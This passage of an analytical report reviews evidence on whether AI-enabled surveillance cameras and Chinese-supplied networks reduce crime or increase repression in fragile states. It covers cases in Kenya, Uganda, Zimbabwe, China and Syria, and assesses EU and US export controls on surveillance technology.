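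The claim that the system saved lives rests on weak testimony. One witness Francois quotes was a police officer who was in training at the time and watched the attack on television. Another was a Huawei public affairs director. Neither gave response times with and without the system. The cameras may have shortened the 2019 attack, though they did not prevent it. The 2013 siege of Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, before the system existed, lasted four days, but Kenya's security forces also had five years to learn from that siege before the 2019 attack.

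Surveillance can also provoke attacks. In Mogadishu, al-Shabaab has targeted businesses that have cameras. This suggests that the group considers the cameras a threat, which is some evidence that they help the police. But the cameras also put shopkeepers in danger, so a fair estimate of their effect on violence would have to subtract the attacks they provoke from the ones they prevent.

The best statistical evidence on insurgency comes from *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann, 2015), which studied the growth of Iraq's mobile network between 2004 and 2009. Insurgent violence fell as coverage expanded, both across districts and around new masts. Insurgents could use the phones too, but phones seem to have helped the security forces more. Residents could report a bomb without being seen at a police station, and the security forces could intercept calls.

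Shapiro and Weidmann consider their results consistent with the view that information from civilians is the main limit on insurgent violence. If so, the benefit depends on whether people want to help the security forces. A government that uses its network to arrest peaceful critics may lose tips about bombers. The Iraqi study did not test face recognition or cameras, so it is better evidence for a stabilising effect from communications than from safe-city systems.

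### How the evidence differs by threat

The case for a stabilising effect is strongest for crimes that offenders commit in public, on impulse or for small gains.

| Threat | Best evidence | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and robbery in public | Falls of about 17–33% near cameras in three Latin American countries, with some displacement in Ecuador | Good for working systems, uncertain in fragile states |
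| Violence in public | Fall of 26% in reported violent crime near cameras in Medellín | Moderate, mainly from one city |
| Domestic violence | No measurable effect of cameras in Montevideo | Very weak |
| Bombings and armed raids | Accounts of the police response in Nairobi | Weak for prevention, plausible for response |
| Insurgency | Less violence as Iraq's phone network grew | Moderate for phones, very weak for cameras |

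The table omits extortion and communal violence because none of these studies measured how cameras affect them. Extortion is a main source of income for Medellín's gangs, and demands can come by telephone or from a neighbour whom the victim is too frightened to name. Cameras might help police trace a mob after a communal attack, but they may be of little use if local officers sympathise with the attackers.

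### What people would trade for safety

People may want cameras even if the evidence for them is uncertain. Apostolakis, Badunenko and colleagues (2026), in *The trade-off between security and privacy*, started from Lahore's camera project but surveyed two other Pakistani cities, Multan and Rawalpindi, which did not yet have a similar system. They analysed 915 answers to questions about matters such as the number of cameras, daily exposure to them, the expected fall in crime and an annual security fee.

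They modelled a person's wellbeing as ln S + β ln P, where S is security, P is privacy and β is the weight of privacy relative to security. Their estimates of β were 0.56 in Multan and 0.58 in Rawalpindi, so respondents gave privacy a little more than half the weight they gave security. Older people in Multan gave security more relative weight than younger people did, and women's preferences did not differ measurably from men's in either city.

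These numbers may not represent the two cities, because the researchers used a convenience sample. One of the researchers was the head of Islamabad's police, and a panel of police officers decided how much weight each answer carried in the security and privacy scores. Some answers automatically raised one score and lowered the other. For example, wanting more cameras raised a person's security score and lowered their privacy score, so the method built in part of the trade-off it was meant to measure. Apostolakis and colleagues report that other weights gave similar results, but weights that still count an answer in opposite directions would have the same problem.

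Trust in the authorities may also affect whether cameras make people feel safer. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared police spending on cameras with household surveys in China, which is not on the World Bank's list of fragile states. Local residents felt safer where spending was higher, but migrants generally did not. The association was also negligible in cities where people had little trust in local officials. In a fragile state, cameras may therefore be least reassuring to the residents who most distrust the police.

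The Pakistani respondents weighed a promised fall in crime against a loss of privacy they had not yet experienced. Someone who would accept cameras if they halved robberies might refuse them if robberies stayed the same.

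## Whether surveillance increases repression

Surveillance technology seems to increase repression mainly where governments already face few checks. The broadest evidence is a study of Huawei's projects in 64 countries, but most of those projects were telephone and internet networks, so the study is weak evidence about cameras and face recognition. The evidence on cameras consists of a comparison of Chinese counties, a few well-documented cases and interviews with activists.

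### Huawei projects and digital repression

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examines 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, that AidData recorded between 2000 and 2017. It tests whether the recipient governments went on to do more of four things: block political content online, shut down the internet, monitor political content on social media, and arrest people for their posts. Its measures of all four come from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts the same questions about every country and year.

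A simple comparison of countries with and without Huawei projects would mislead, because the recipients tended to be poorer and more populous and to get more Chinese aid. Carter and Carter instead used generalized synthetic control to estimate what each recipient's score would have been without its project. They first identified patterns over time in the scores of countries that received no Huawei project. They then measured how closely each recipient's scores followed those patterns before its project, using at least five years of data. Finally, they extended the patterns into later years to predict the recipient's score, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score.

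Suppose an autocracy scored 0.5 for internet filtering before it received a Huawei network, and the model predicts a score of 0.7 five years later without the network. If the actual score is 1.1, the estimated effect is 0.4, not the full rise of 0.6.

Carter and Carter ran the analysis separately for autocracies and democracies. The table shows the estimated effects of receiving a project worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses a second method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in recipient countries with the change in other countries over the same period.

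| Outcome | Democracies | Autocracies | Autocracies, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.077 (0.052) | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.262 (0.070) |
| Internet shutdowns | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.433 (0.102) | 0.283 (0.063) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.203 (0.135) | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.041 (0.064) |
| Arrests for online content | −0.180 (0.176) | 0.207 (0.077) | 0.133 (0.066) |

In autocracies, all four kinds of repression increased. Carter and Carter estimate that the first three effects equal a fifth to a quarter of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and that the effect on arrests equals about a tenth. The margins of error are wide, with a 95% confidence interval for arrests of about 0.06 to 0.36.

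Carter and Carter summarise the result for democracies as no effect, but elsewhere say more carefully that they found no "clear or consistent" effect. When they included projects worth as little as $250,000, filtering in democracies rose by a statistically significant 0.140 (standard error 0.059). The estimate for social media monitoring in democracies is about half the estimate for autocracies, but both are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal.

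### How well the result holds up

The monitoring result is the least robust of the four, although monitoring is the outcome closest to surveillance in the ordinary sense. It almost disappears under the second method, while the other three effects remain but are about a third smaller. Carter and Carter consider the second method less suitable because it can give wrong answers when effects differ between countries or change over time.

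The monitoring result also depends on the cutoff between autocracy and democracy. The main analysis sets it at 0.42 on a V-Dem scale from 0 to 1. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Carter and Carter also try 0.33, which moves some borderline countries into the democratic group. With this lower cutoff, monitoring in democracies rises by 0.394 (standard error 0.188), almost exactly the main estimate for autocracies. Huawei projects may therefore increase monitoring in weak democracies too.

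V-Dem's scores could also be biased because they are experts' judgements. An expert who knows that a government has bought a Chinese network may assume that the government also spies on its citizens. To check this, Carter and Carter tested whether other Chinese involvement, such as aid and arms, had similar apparent effects. The article reports that it did not, but in the appendix, large amounts of Chinese official finance were associated with more monitoring (0.309, standard error 0.132) and more arrests (0.186, standard error 0.077) in autocracies. Experts may be reacting to China's presence, or governments close to China may become more repressive for other reasons.

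Secret contracts add more uncertainty. Carter and Carter argue that secrecy makes their estimates too low, because some countries in the comparison group probably had unrecorded Huawei projects. That would be true if AidData missed contracts at random. But contracts may be easier to find where journalists are already investigating repression, in which case the estimates could be too high.

The projects also varied. By value, about 90% were in communications and most of the rest in energy. Education was the second most common by number, and many education projects trained officials to use the equipment. Carter and Carter had too little detail to tell camera systems from telephone networks, so they used price as a rough guide to what a project contained. None of their four outcomes measures the use of cameras. The projects end in 2017, before current AI models and several of the largest African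 camera contracts.

Carter and Carter also conclude that the effect is specific to Huawei, because growth in internet, broadband and telephone use had no similar effect. But they did not compare Huawei's networks with those of other suppliers. A government might have used a European network in the same way.

### Who receives Huawei projects

Democracies received about 55% of the money in the Huawei data, but Indonesia alone accounts for $391 million. Nearly 70% of the rest went to autocracies. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, adds that the US group Freedom House rates only one of the top 20 recipients, Costa Rica, as "Free". However, Carter and Carter found no link between regime type and the value of Huawei projects after accounting for population, income, Chinese aid and other factors.

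Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that China's exports of surveillance AI lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. Both findings can be right, because they concern different products. Almost every poor government wants a cheap telephone network, whether or not it tolerates critics, while face recognition is useful mainly to police and security services. The comparisons also differ, because Carter and Carter did not compare Huawei with other exporters. Carter and Carter measured instability by coup attempts, which would miss a country with large protests and a loyal army.

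This difference makes it harder to establish how face recognition affects repression. If governments buy it because they already plan to arrest protesters, arrests will rise after the purchase even if the cameras don't help police make them.

### Selective arrests in China

China allows a better test, although it is not a fragile state, because its government introduced surveillance systems in some counties before others. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) used this staggered start to study the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. Xu's theory is that a ruler who can't tell who is hostile has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with welfare spending, but that once surveillance identifies the likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper.

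The first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If someone on a police list of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Counties that completed this phase early later spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than other counties. The two figures come from different statistical methods, and Xu treats them as lower and upper bounds. Some of the extra money may have gone toward fighting ordinary crime.

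The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared political detentions there with those in other counties, using a US congressional commission's list of prisoners. Each pilot county detained about 0.095 more people a year (standard error 0.028). That is a large increase relative to the county average of 0.13, but it amounts to only about 63 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilots. The real number is probably higher, because the list includes only cases that human rights groups learned about.

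By 2017 the two groups of counties had similar numbers again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to avoid surveillance, but could not test either explanation. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase, as the theory predicts.

These effects may be smaller in a state with fewer police. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed in *Surveillance State* (Cheung 2024), attributes control in China less to face recognition than to the people who carry out surveillance. A fragile state can buy similar cameras much faster than it can recruit and train such a workforce.

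### Internet access and killing in Syria

Surveillance can also change whom a government attacks. During Syria's civil war, the government controlled internet access region by region. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) argues that when people were online, the government could use their communications to find particular opponents. When it cut access, it made organising harder for the opposition but lost that information.

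The pattern of killings fits this argument. Hertie School's *The connection between Internet accessibility and state violence* reports that government violence was more targeted where internet access was better and more indiscriminate where the government restricted it. In a talk on early results, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings in provinces with full access was targeted. The government also killed more people during shutdowns, especially in areas that opposition groups were contesting.

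This does not prove that soldiers used surveillance to select their victims. An army may cut a town's internet because it is about to shell the town, in which case the planned attack would explain both the shutdown and the indiscriminate deaths. The figures also don't show whether soldiers found a particular victim through a message, an informer or a checkpoint. If the explanation is right, though, more precise repression could spare some bystanders while making it more dangerous to organise.

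### Uganda's surveillance of Bobi Wine

Uganda, which the OECD counted as fragile in its 2022 report, has one of the best-documented cases of political surveillance involving a foreign supplier. In 2018 security officials began to track Bobi Wine, a musician who ran against President Yoweri Museveni in 2021. The main source is a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation. According to Carter and Carter, officials installed spyware on Wine's phone, and police then asked Huawei engineers who shared their office to help operate it. The engineers helped them intercept encrypted messages, listen in on his phone and track his location. Huawei denied the newspaper's allegations.

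The newspaper also reported contacts with Algeria, where Huawei had installed a video surveillance system. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) quotes a Ugandan security official about a 2017 visit there: "We discussed hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security."

Wine's case is about spyware and technical help and is not evidence that cameras were important. Kampala's earlier Huawei project had provided only 20 cameras at 10 locations, but in 2019 the government signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for cameras in Kampala and other large cities. In November 2020, Quartz reported that Uganda was using Huawei's face recognition to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests.

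The crackdown counts as a repressive effect only if the police used the cameras against peaceful critics, and some of the people arrested may instead have been filmed attacking shops. Even if court records distinguished between these groups, researchers would still need to know how many of those arrested the police could have found through informers or phone records alone.

Ugandan law did little to limit surveillance. The 1995 constitution guarantees privacy, but a 2010 law let the government monitor private communications. Laws from 2011 and 2022 gave the authorities broad powers to punish online speech, with sentences of up to ten years. A police unit could therefore follow many of the rules and still use its equipment against the opposition.

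More recent research suggests that political surveillance in Uganda has continued. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda new report details surveillance and spyware network that is endangering journalists* describes a study by the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness, which found both broad monitoring and targeted spyware in Uganda and several other African countries.

### Self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe

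People who believe the state is watching them may stop doing things that would have led to an arrest. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed opposition members, journalists, human rights defenders and civil society leaders, 32 of them in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The World Bank's last combined list placed Zimbabwe under institutional and social fragility.

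Interviewees in Uganda and Zimbabwe described similar changes, and many had become careful about what they said or posted. A Ugandan who used to criticise the government plainly on television said station owners, who feared surveillance themselves, had asked for a softer tone: "now I have to talk in parables". A Zimbabwean artist had turned down well-paid work because it might cause trouble with the authorities. Another Zimbabwean said the information in about a third of their tweets came from people who were afraid to post it themselves.

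Surveillance also made it harder to organise. Some people avoided activists they thought the state was watching, so the activists lost contacts even if the police never approached those contacts. One Zimbabwean activist had stopped trying to organise large demonstrations and instead held small ones with trusted friends, because a stranger might be an informer.

These interviews can't show how common self-censorship is. Murray and colleagues chose people who had experienced or strongly suspected surveillance, and all of them did work that challenged the government. An ordinary trader in Kampala may hardly think about the cameras. Murray and colleagues also did not try to separate the effects of digital surveillance from those of informers, arrests and torture. In Zimbabwe, where interviewees feared forced disappearance, a government without AI could cause much of the same self-censorship.

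*‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, also describes varied effects in Zimbabwe. Its title closely matches the words of a person Murray and colleagues quote, and several researchers worked on both studies. The two therefore probably draw on some of the same interviews and should not count as independent evidence.

### Repression without working AI

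Some surveillance systems are too poorly maintained to help a government repress anyone. Nigeria's idle cameras could not have identified a protester, and a control room without trained staff may be little more useful. Feldstein (2020), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, said that safe cities were "most likely" not yet a major tool of digital repression in Africa. Most governments there relied on arrests, internet shutdowns and spyware aimed at particular people, which need less money and fewer skilled staff than a city-wide camera network. He expected surveillance technology to strengthen repression in states with capable security forces, such as Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe, and to matter less in weaker states.

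That assessment is more than six years old, and Feldstein expected such networks to spread. His point about capacity still applies. At Myanmar's checkpoints, for example, officers can make arrests by looking up an identity number, without face recognition.

Gagliardone objects more broadly that a recipient's own politics matter more than Chinese supply. In his view, China mostly provided what African governments asked for and did not impose a model. Ethiopia received almost half of China's loans for African communications between 2000 and 2016, about $3.2 billion of $6.8 billion. But the United States had trained Ethiopia's intelligence services to intercept communications, and Ethiopia also bought spyware from European companies, so its agents could have used both to collect data from a Chinese-built network.

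Gagliardone also points out that Ethiopia became more open after Abiy Ahmed took office as prime minister in 2018, even though it kept the Chinese-built network. War broke out in Tigray a month before the paper appeared, but this reversal supports his main argument. The network stayed much the same while Ethiopia allowed more press freedom and then, within a few years, went to war, so the equipment alone cannot explain either change.

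His evidence is weaker on whether Chinese technology makes a repressive government worse. Loan totals and a few countries' histories can't show what those governments would have done without the equipment. Carter and Carter tried to make that comparison, and their results suggest that the technology adds to repression in autocracies. In both accounts, its effect depends heavily on who receives it.

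### Which institutions seem to matter

Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, illustrates how institutions can stop misuse. In 2018 its president quietly created a unit that gathered confidential personal data from government agencies. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings and the president closed the unit. There is no sign that the unit depended on Huawei equipment, so the case is evidence about checks on data misuse in general.

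Carter and Carter also tested which features of a democracy change the effect of Huawei projects. Freedom for parties and civil society groups to organise, the rule of law, and journalists' freedom from harassment seemed to offer the most protection. Their figures imply that a Huawei project would raise the monitoring score by about 0.54 in a democracy scoring 0.5 on V-Dem's rule-of-law scale, which runs from 0 to 1, but lower it by about 0.18 in one scoring 0.9. Free elections offered less consistent protection, perhaps because voters can't punish surveillance they don't know about.

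Institutions probably matter, because the gap between autocracies and democracies is large for filtering and shutdowns, and the case histories fit it. Which institution matters most is much less certain. Countries with independent courts usually also have freer journalists and stronger civil society groups, so the data can't easily separate their effects. The tests also rely on difference-in-differences, which Carter and Carter consider a less suitable method, and they call their answers tentative.

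The tests of individual institutions cover only democracies, so they cannot show whether one independent court or newspaper would restrain the police in an autocracy such as Uganda, or in a country where the government does not control its security forces.

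## What export controls have stopped

An exporting country's government may be able to block sales of surveillance tools to states whose own courts and newspapers cannot restrain the police. One large supplier left dozens of repressive countries after the United States used export controls against it. But these controls cover tools for hacking phones and intercepting calls much better than cameras or face recognition, and European governments approve almost all the applications they receive to export surveillance tools.

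### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company in the European Union (EU) wants to sell an IMSI catcher to the police in the capital with the bus station. The device imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and officers can identify them and intercept their traffic. The police say they need it to find the bombing suspects.

The company first checks the EU's control list. Telecommunications interception systems are on it, so the company has to ask its national authority for a licence. It would usually need no licence for ordinary street cameras.

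The authority then has to identify the end user, the body that will operate the device. "The police" may be too vague an answer if the bomb squad shares its equipment with a unit that watches the opposition. The company may also be selling to the police through a distributor. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) list warning signs for exporters, such as an end user that belongs to armed forces with a history of repression in a conflict, which describes much of the security sector in some fragile states.

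The end use is what the police will do with the device. They may sign a statement promising to search only for bombing suspects, but the device can still record every phone at a march.

The authority weighs all this against rules that the EU first wrote for arms exports. The EU's 2008 Common Position requires governments to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression, which includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. The EU regulation on dual-use goods only requires authorities to consider that risk, along with security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion to another user. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that this requirement is too weak to prevent harmful exports.

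The licensing authority has much less influence once a phone-tracking device has been delivered. It can refuse later licences for parts or replacements, but it cannot see whose phones the police are tracking. It also cannot recall the device if the government falls and new rulers take control of it.

### Why the list leaves out most cameras

The EU takes its list of surveillance items largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 governments on exports of arms and dual-use goods. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides how to enforce the common list. China, the main supplier of safe-city systems in Africa, does not take part.

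Scandals over the use of surveillance technology shaped the list. The Libyan government's use of interception equipment prompted controls on such equipment in 2012. The following year, the participating governments added systems for operating intrusion software, which secretly gives access to someone's phone or computer, and systems for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale. According to Human Rights Watch, researchers had by then found evidence that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar were using FinFisher, a European hacking product. FinFisher's maker denied that the programs they had identified were its own.

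These products have few uses outside police and intelligence work, so Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute call them "single-use" technologies. In 2024 they found that the EU list included no "truly dual-use" surveillance tools, because governments feared that listing them would disrupt legitimate trade in cybersecurity products.

The same face recognition software can unlock a phone, check a passport or search a crowd for march organisers. Export control lists describe products by their technical features, which are the same whoever is on the watchlist. A rule covering all such software would require licences for many harmless sales, while a narrower one might miss software that police could easily adapt.

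Adding new items is also slow. Switzerland proposed controls on services that trick phone companies into revealing a user's location, but SIPRI considered agreement unlikely because of political divisions in the group. A government can instead add items to its own list, as Germany and Spain have done for systems that store surveillance data. The EU updated its list again in September 2026, adding items including chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

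### Europe's catch-all control

The EU tried to close these gaps with Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Article 5 is a catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item when its expected use is harmful. It applies to "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

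Under Article 5, a company needs a licence if the national authority informs it that an item is, or may be, intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the authority has not informed it, but the company learns from its own checks that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

An authority can act when misuse "may be" intended, but the guidelines say that a company is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the planned misuse, not just of a theoretical risk. They add that awareness requires the company to take steps to learn about the risks, and Germany's export authority warns exporters that deliberately looking away may count as awareness.

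Suppose a European company wants to sell face-matching software for the cameras at the bus station. The EU's October 2024 guidelines name face recognition among the technologies that may need particular vigilance, and say that software able to monitor or analyse stored video could fall within the definition. But the company must also ask whether the software was designed mainly for covert surveillance. If it developed the software mostly for identity checks, the answer is probably no.

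It is also unclear whether surveillance with visible cameras is covert. SIPRI doubts that software using such footage would meet the definition. Under the guidelines, however, surveillance in a public place may count as covert if the authorities use the data for a purpose that people don't know about. For example, the system might qualify if the government told travellers that the cameras were there to catch bombers and then used them to follow march organisers. The company would still need to know about that plan before the sale.

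Ordinary cameras that film people in public places are outside the definition because, according to the guidelines, they do not collect data from information and telecommunication systems. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the guidelines' examples of technologies that may need vigilance, but the guidelines exclude these cameras under their video surveillance heading. A complete system that combines cameras with AI could still be covered, so a safe city system might need a licence as a package even if most of its parts would not need one separately.

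SIPRI found that the catch-all had seen limited use by October 2024, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contained none. Exporters also have a reason not to notify the authorities of a risk, because they could lose the sale.

### Thirteen refusals in a year

EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software. The applications covered 71 destinations.

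| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The figures give little support to the idea that the EU blocks much of this trade. In *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, Ramy Raoof Halim (2026) describes the European trade with the Middle East and North Africa as largely unchecked and blames weak EU controls. But the low refusal rate does not prove that officials approve applications without checking them. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the controls could stop some sales that never appear in the figures. The number of refusals also fell too little to show that officials had become more lenient.

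Under the reporting guidelines the Commission issued in January 2024, governments list applications by type of item and by destination in different tables, and report licences and refusals only as totals. The public can therefore learn that someone applied to export to a certain country, but usually not what the product was or whether the authority approved it.

The Commission says that so few companies sell these products that more detailed figures could identify the sellers. That could well happen in a country with a single exporter. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation calls for information on items and destinations, not company names, and that its drafters wanted the public to be able to scrutinise exports.

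### Bulgaria, Azerbaijan, Poland and Rwanda

To fill the gap, Human Rights Watch requested the underlying data from all 27 EU governments. Seven provided documents, and eight licensing authorities, two of them regional, said they had reported no such exports. The other 12 requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. The findings therefore cover particular licences and are not a sample of the whole European trade.

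Human Rights Watch could sometimes work out from incomplete tables what a country had approved for sale. Poland's data for 2023 included applications for only one type of item, telecommunications interception systems, and no refusals. Rwanda was among the destinations, so Poland must have licensed interception systems for Rwanda. Bulgaria reported licences instead of applications, and its figures showed that it had approved intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022.

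Rwanda is in the OECD's high-fragility band, while Azerbaijan was not on the World Bank's last combined list. Human Rights Watch cites evidence that both governments had used surveillance tools against journalists and activists before these exports. The findings concern phone interception and hacking, not cameras or face recognition.

Poland's economy ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of human rights abuse and that "no such risk was identified". Human Rights Watch reports that Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware product, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. It is hard to see how a review that considered this record could find no risk. The officials may have known more about the end user, which the public data do not identify.

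Bulgaria's economy minister wrote that the ministry had "zero tolerance for abuses" and did not allow exports that conflicted with human rights commitments. The ministry declined to discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. The Commission, which oversees the regulation, replied that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

Human Rights Watch (2026) reported on Bulgarian licensing records for Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with the maker of Pegasus. The records cover 2018 to 2023 and name 15 destinations, including Azerbaijan, Ghana, Guatemala and the United Arab Emirates. Bulgaria licensed the export of phone-tracking software, software that can probably intercept calls remotely, and IMSI catchers. The customers included intelligence services, police, armed forces and private companies.

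Circles did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions. Each licence was valid for one year, so the Bulgarian authority could regularly reconsider a customer. But a licence only permits export, and the records do not show whether Circles delivered anything. Some of the licences predate the 2021 regulation, so they are weaker evidence that the new rules failed.

A destination alone does not show that a sale was wrong. The Bulgarian data that Human Rights Watch received in its earlier research also include Ukraine, which has needed to intercept an invading army's communications, and Uganda, where officials have tracked an opposition leader's phone. To judge a licence, outsiders would need to know the product, the unit that received it and the reasons for approval.

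Some exports avoid these rules because a product counts as a cyber-surveillance item only if it is "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that bypass a phone's passcode and extract its messages, contacts and location history. Sweden's licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may not meet this definition. Trade data show that MSAB exported them to India from 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had misused them.

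The regulation required the Commission to evaluate these rules, including Article 5. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The Commission must report its main findings to the European Parliament and the Council. Human Rights Watch wants the Commission to require public reports that link each type of item to its destination, and to require exporters to publish their risk assessments. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission is also considering new security threats and lighter paperwork for business. The evaluation could therefore lead to looser rules as well as tighter ones.

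### American lists and crime-control rules

The United States has stronger tools because it can restrict supplies to a named foreign organisation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which names companies, government bodies and other organisations that threaten US security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send them US goods or technology, and BIS often refuses. By July 2024, BIS had added 103 entities for human rights reasons, according to its proposal in the Federal Register (2024).

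Listing does not prohibit a company from selling its own products abroad, so police in Kampala can still buy cameras from a maker that BIS has listed. The effect on the police is indirect. The company may have to find other chips or software, which can raise its costs or lower the quality of its products.

Separate crime-control rules cover some police equipment, such as restraints and fingerprint analysers. BIS generally looks favourably on applications to export these items unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use them to abuse human rights. In October 2020, BIS extended the human rights test to items it controls for other reasons. Civil disorder is common in fragile states, so officials often have grounds to examine applications more closely.

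In July 2024 BIS proposed much broader controls, including a licence requirement for any item on the US control list that the exporter knew was going to a "foreign-security end user". That term covered bodies with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and private contractors doing such work. The requirement would have applied only to countries under a US arms embargo or wider embargo, or designated by the US as state sponsors of terrorism, so it would have covered Myanmar but not Uganda or Pakistan.

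The proposal would also have added face recognition to the control list, aiming at systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). Most phone-unlocking software would not have been covered. The proposal would also have restricted the support Americans gave to certain security bodies on the Entity List, even when no American product was involved. Allegations that Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police intercept Bobi Wine's messages suggest that support can matter as much as equipment.

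The proposal does not appear to have become law. BIS placed it at the final-rule stage in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), but the Federal Register's website still displayed it as a proposal in August 2026. A 2025 agenda summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg included a withdrawn rule on crime-control items, but that may have been a different rule from the face recognition proposal.

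US policy now puts more emphasis on promoting AI exports. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", including hardware, models and applications, to countries that join an American AI alliance. The plan also calls for stronger enforcement against the diversion of AI computing power. The policy's stated aim is to win customers for American technology, though a police force that joins a government programme under it may still need a licence for particular items.

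### Sandvine's change of course

Sandvine, a Canadian company, sells deep packet inspection equipment that internet providers can use to manage traffic and governments can use to censor it. BIS put the company on the Entity List in February 2024. Egypt's government had used its products to censor news and human rights activists online, according to Law360. Egypt was not on the World Bank's last combined list.

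Eight months later, BIS removed the company from the Entity List, citing changes in its management and business practices (*Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that Sandvine had left 32 countries that BIS called non-democratic and planned to leave another 24. It had also created a committee to review the ethics of business decisions, brought human rights experts into its leadership and begun monitoring for misuse in its remaining markets. Sandvine (2024) said it would sell only in democratic countries.

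Sandvine's withdrawal is the clearest sign that export controls can change a company's conduct. Its scale and timing make it likely that the listing contributed. A Commerce Department official called the case "a clear example" of how the list could shape corporate behaviour, according to CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms*. The US government has an interest in presenting its policy as a success, but the digital rights group Access Now, which had campaigned against the company, also credited sanctions and public pressure. In *Proceed with caution* (2024), however, Access Now warned that it was too early to know whether the reforms would last.

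The listing was only one cause. Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, before BIS listed it. The company was also unusually vulnerable to American pressure because it needed US technology and had customers in rich democracies. A supplier with its own source of parts and a large domestic market might tolerate being listed.

A company's withdrawal can also leave a government's capabilities almost unchanged. After Sandvine withdrew from Pakistan, the Chinese filter company Geedge reportedly replaced it, and the available evidence does not show that Pakistanis gained freer access to the internet.

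### Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and Hikvision and Dahua in October 2019. Their products have remained important to police in some fragile states. Ugandan police were using Huawei's face recognition in November 2020, a year and a half after the listing. The listing may still have reduced Huawei's sales.

To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare each company's contracts in fragile states before and after 2019 with those of similar suppliers that were not on the list. Total revenue would be a poor substitute, because Hikvision could make up for lost business in the United States by selling more to fragile states in Africa. Researchers would also need contract prices, since a company that loses access to American chips may still win a tender by offering a discount.

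The database of surveillance AI deals compiled by Beraja and colleagues ends only two years after the listings, too soon to settle the question. Those two years also included the pandemic, which disrupted public spending and construction. Later contracts would be a better test if researchers could find them, but secrecy is common in this trade.

American restrictions on a supplier can also affect customers who have done nothing wrong. If Hikvision can no longer get a component, a city that uses its cameras only to find stolen cars may have as much trouble repairing them as a city whose police use them to track protesters.

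### Rules outside Europe and the United States

China's own Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and more detailed rules on dual-use items followed in December 2024. Officials can consider the end user and the end use, and they can refuse exports that threaten China's security or interests. The law has no explicit human rights test like the EU's. China could use it to withhold a system from a country it had fallen out with, while approving the same system for a friendly government that jails critics.

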